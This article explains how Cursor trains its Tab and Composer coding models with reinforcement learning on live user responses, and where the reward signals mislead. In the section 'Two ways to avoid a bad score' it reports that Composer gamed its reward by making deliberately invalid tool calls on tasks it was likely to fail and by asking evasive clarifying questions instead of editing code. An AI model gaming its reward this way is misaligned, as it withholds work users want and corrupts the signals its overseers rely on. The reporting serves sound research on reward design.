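Tab has no separate reward model. Training uses people's responses directly, through a policy gradient method. The model varies its suggestions at random, and training makes those with high rewards more likely:

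change in the model ∝ average of (reward × gradient of log π(suggestion | code))

Here π is the probability that the current model gives this suggestion for this code. The formula works only if the suggestions in the average come from that model.

Suppose that in one kind of situation, Tab shows a short suggestion 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time. Users accept 30% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, so the average rewards are 0.05 and 0.25. Training correctly moves Tab towards the long suggestion. But by the time Tab shows each of them half the time, the old log still has nine short suggestions for every long one. Those nine earn a total of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the long one, so the formula now pushes Tab back towards the short suggestion, which users accept less often. In a fresh log the two would be equally common, and training would keep moving Tab towards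 the long one.

Reweighting old clicks can correct for this, but it can't supply responses to suggestions the old model never made. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

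Most of this gain could have come from hiding suggestions that programmers would have rejected, rather than from writing better code. If Cursor had kept the old model and hidden 21% of its suggestions, all of which programmers would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. No real filter is that accurate, so some of the suggestions probably did improve.

### Ten seconds to decide

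Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing Tab, but there's no equally obvious sign that they've rejected one. The team behind RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, had to define rejection when it reproduced Cursor's method with a free coding plugin. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), the plugin records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds.

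Some people need more than 10 seconds to respond to a suggestion. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, recorded how 55 students in a programming course responded to one-line suggestions. Students took an average of 12.2 seconds to do anything after seeing a suggestion, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Experienced programmers are probably faster, and the average includes suggestions that students ignored, but a 10-second limit would probably still turn some acceptances into rejections.

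The limit would also affect some suggestions more than others, because long or unfamiliar code takes longer to read. Suppose users would accept 35% of long suggestions, but 40% of those acceptances would take more than 10 seconds. The logged acceptance rate would then be 21%. That is below the threshold under Tab's simplified reward, so the model would learn to withhold suggestions that people want. With a 20-second limit, the same suggestions might be above the threshold.

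The rest of RLinf's rule can mislabel responses too. The students in Hutchison and colleagues' study occasionally typed out a suggestion letter by letter, which RLinf's plugin would record as a rejection because typing counts as making other edits. The students also changed the code immediately after pressing Tab about as often as they left it alone (an average of 17.7 and 17.1 times each), and the plugin would record both as acceptances. A tool could instead count a rejection only when the user presses Escape, but then most unwanted suggestions would get no label.

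RLinf had too few users, so it used another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead of having programmers accept or reject them. Training raised a small code model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, higher than the score of a model about 20 times its size. This is evidence that the training software works, but it doesn't show how well the rule works with real programmers.

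### A new Composer every five hours

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in March 2026 that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

Cursor therefore trains Composer on live sessions as well. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may work with several versions of Composer in one day.

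In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no starting values, but if users had previously kept 60% of edits and complained after 10% of responses, those shares would now be 61.4% and 9.7%. These improvements are small for any one user but could be worth having across a product as large as Cursor.

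Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures of the agent's quality that the company uses when it tests changes to the software around the model. The first, "Keep Rate", is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase after fixed intervals. The second is user satisfaction, which a language model judges from what the user writes next. A request for the next feature counts as a good sign, and a pasted error message as a bad one. Both measures can mislead, because a programmer may move on before running the code.

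If Composer's reward uses the same signals that the A/B test measures, the test isn't an independent check. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update wasn't independent either.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways, both of which depended on what the software logged.

An agent reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are short structured instructions to other programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail.

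On hard tasks, throwing out examples with broken calls makes the model more likely to produce them. Most valid attempts at these tasks fail, and training makes those attempts less likely. A discarded example doesn't push the model in any direction, but the probabilities of everything the model might do must add up to 1, so some of the probability lost by valid attempts goes to broken calls. Suppose a success scores +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A valid attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

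The arithmetic is the same as in Tab, where showing nothing always scores 0, so the model learns to hold back weak suggestions. Cursor intended that effect in Tab, but in Composer it was an accidental result of a rule for cleaning the data.

In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and without a change the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the decline in their monitoring and adjusted the reward until the rate of edits was stable. They haven't published the new formula.

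A better reward would have to distinguish useful questions from evasive ones. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of being right, so it is worth −0.2 on the same scale. If the user's answer to a question raises that chance to 80%, the later edit is worth 0.6 and the question was useful. If the answer doesn't help, the question wasted the user's time. A reward that scores each response separately gives both questions 0. Scoring the finished task, with a small penalty for each question, would give the useful question a higher score.

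Training on hearts had the opposite effect on Meta's assistant, which came to ask about half as many follow-up questions. Most coding agents probably ask too few questions, so a fix that simply penalised questions could do harm. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

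Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to finish their work and won't tolerate it, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is a good argument about failures that users can see, such as a broken command or an agent that asks questions instead of writing code. Cursor caught the drop in edits by watching a chart, though, and doesn't mention user complaints. Users are much less help with a flaw they don't notice, because the code stays in the project and is rewarded as a success.

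### Whose habits the model learns

Acceptance also depends on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that programmers who had accepted more suggestions in the past, and a larger share of them, were more likely to accept new ones. Cursor reports from its own data that less experienced programmers accept Tab's suggestions more readily, while acceptance of agents' edits rises with experience. It attributes decisions about agents' edits partly to each user's threshold for applying generated code.

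A few people also produce most of the data. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, while someone in the top 1% generates between 30,000 and 40,000. If training gives every line equal weight, one such user has as much influence as about 45 median users. These heavy users may be excellent judges of code, or they may accept nearly everything.

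Cursor may train on a user's code, prompts and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. When it is on, customer data "will not be used for training", according to a September 2026 record by ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Banks and other firms with confidential code have the strongest reason to switch it on, so the training data probably contains too little of their work and too much from hobbyists and small projects. Keeping their data out also depends on Cursor's own controls, and The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry into whether those controls had worked.

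### Correct, convenient or unread

Programmers may accept code because it is right, because it is close enough to edit, or because they have stopped reading. Hutchison and colleagues tested whether students were still reading by planting wrong suggestions, such as a line that counted down when the student needed to count up. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Some correlation is inevitable, since anyone who accepts everything will accept the planted lines too. But the result means that a high acceptance rate may come from a careless user as easily as from a good model. Students who accepted more of the planted lines did only slightly worse on the exercise as a whole, perhaps because they could still correct the code afterwards.

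Many programmers who use agents have stopped checking the code. Gergely reported that in one month of 2026, the share of Cursor's users who let agents commit code (save it to the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40%. When these users keep an edit, it may only show that nothing has visibly broken yet, whereas a kept edit used to suggest that somebody had looked at the code and found it acceptable.

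Measuring how much code people keep is still better than counting how often they press the key to accept a suggestion, because it accounts for code they accept and then delete. GitHub has moved in this direction too. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in "accepted and retained characters" for a new Copilot model, alongside a 12% rise in the acceptance rate.

Code that programmers keep isn't necessarily good. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% where people and agents wrote it together. A reward for kept code would therefore favour the sessions with the least human involvement. In those sessions, an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in the shared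 sessions and 0.12 where people wrote all the code.

Baumann and colleagues say that the higher share of kept code may come from better-targeted work or from less scrutiny. The vulnerabilities fit the second explanation, though different kinds of projects could also account for the gap, and not all of a scanner's warnings are real weaknesses. If programmers tend to overlook the same security flaws, training on more sessions won't remove that shared bias.

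Changed code isn't necessarily bad either. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked about 649,000 lines of code after 215 open-source projects had accepted them. Lines attributed to AI agents were not modified any sooner than lines from people in the same projects. About 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, roughly the same proportion as for human code. Others added features, improved the code or adapted it to new conditions. If a reward counted every modified line as a failure, most of its penalties would have nothing to do with mistakes. These findings are reassuring about agents' code, but they cover only code that had already passed whatever review each project required.

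The delay before code is changed makes the problem harder. Among lines that were eventually modified, the median change came about 40 days after the code entered the project. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and its five-hour training cycle is too short to include bugs found a month later. Waiting longer would produce better labels, but they would describe a model that Cursor had replaced many versions earlier, and outdated feedback misleads training. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, but that will help only if users examine the result.

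Researchers who hire raters can catch inattention with control questions, and Hutchison and colleagues' planted suggestions serve the same purpose in an editor. A company can hardly plant faulty lines in its customers' working programs, though. It could more easily run each project's own tests and a security scanner on the code that users keep, and take points off for any problems they find. The scanner would miss some flaws, and the model might learn to write code that passes the tests without working properly, but these checks don't depend on whether anyone read the code.
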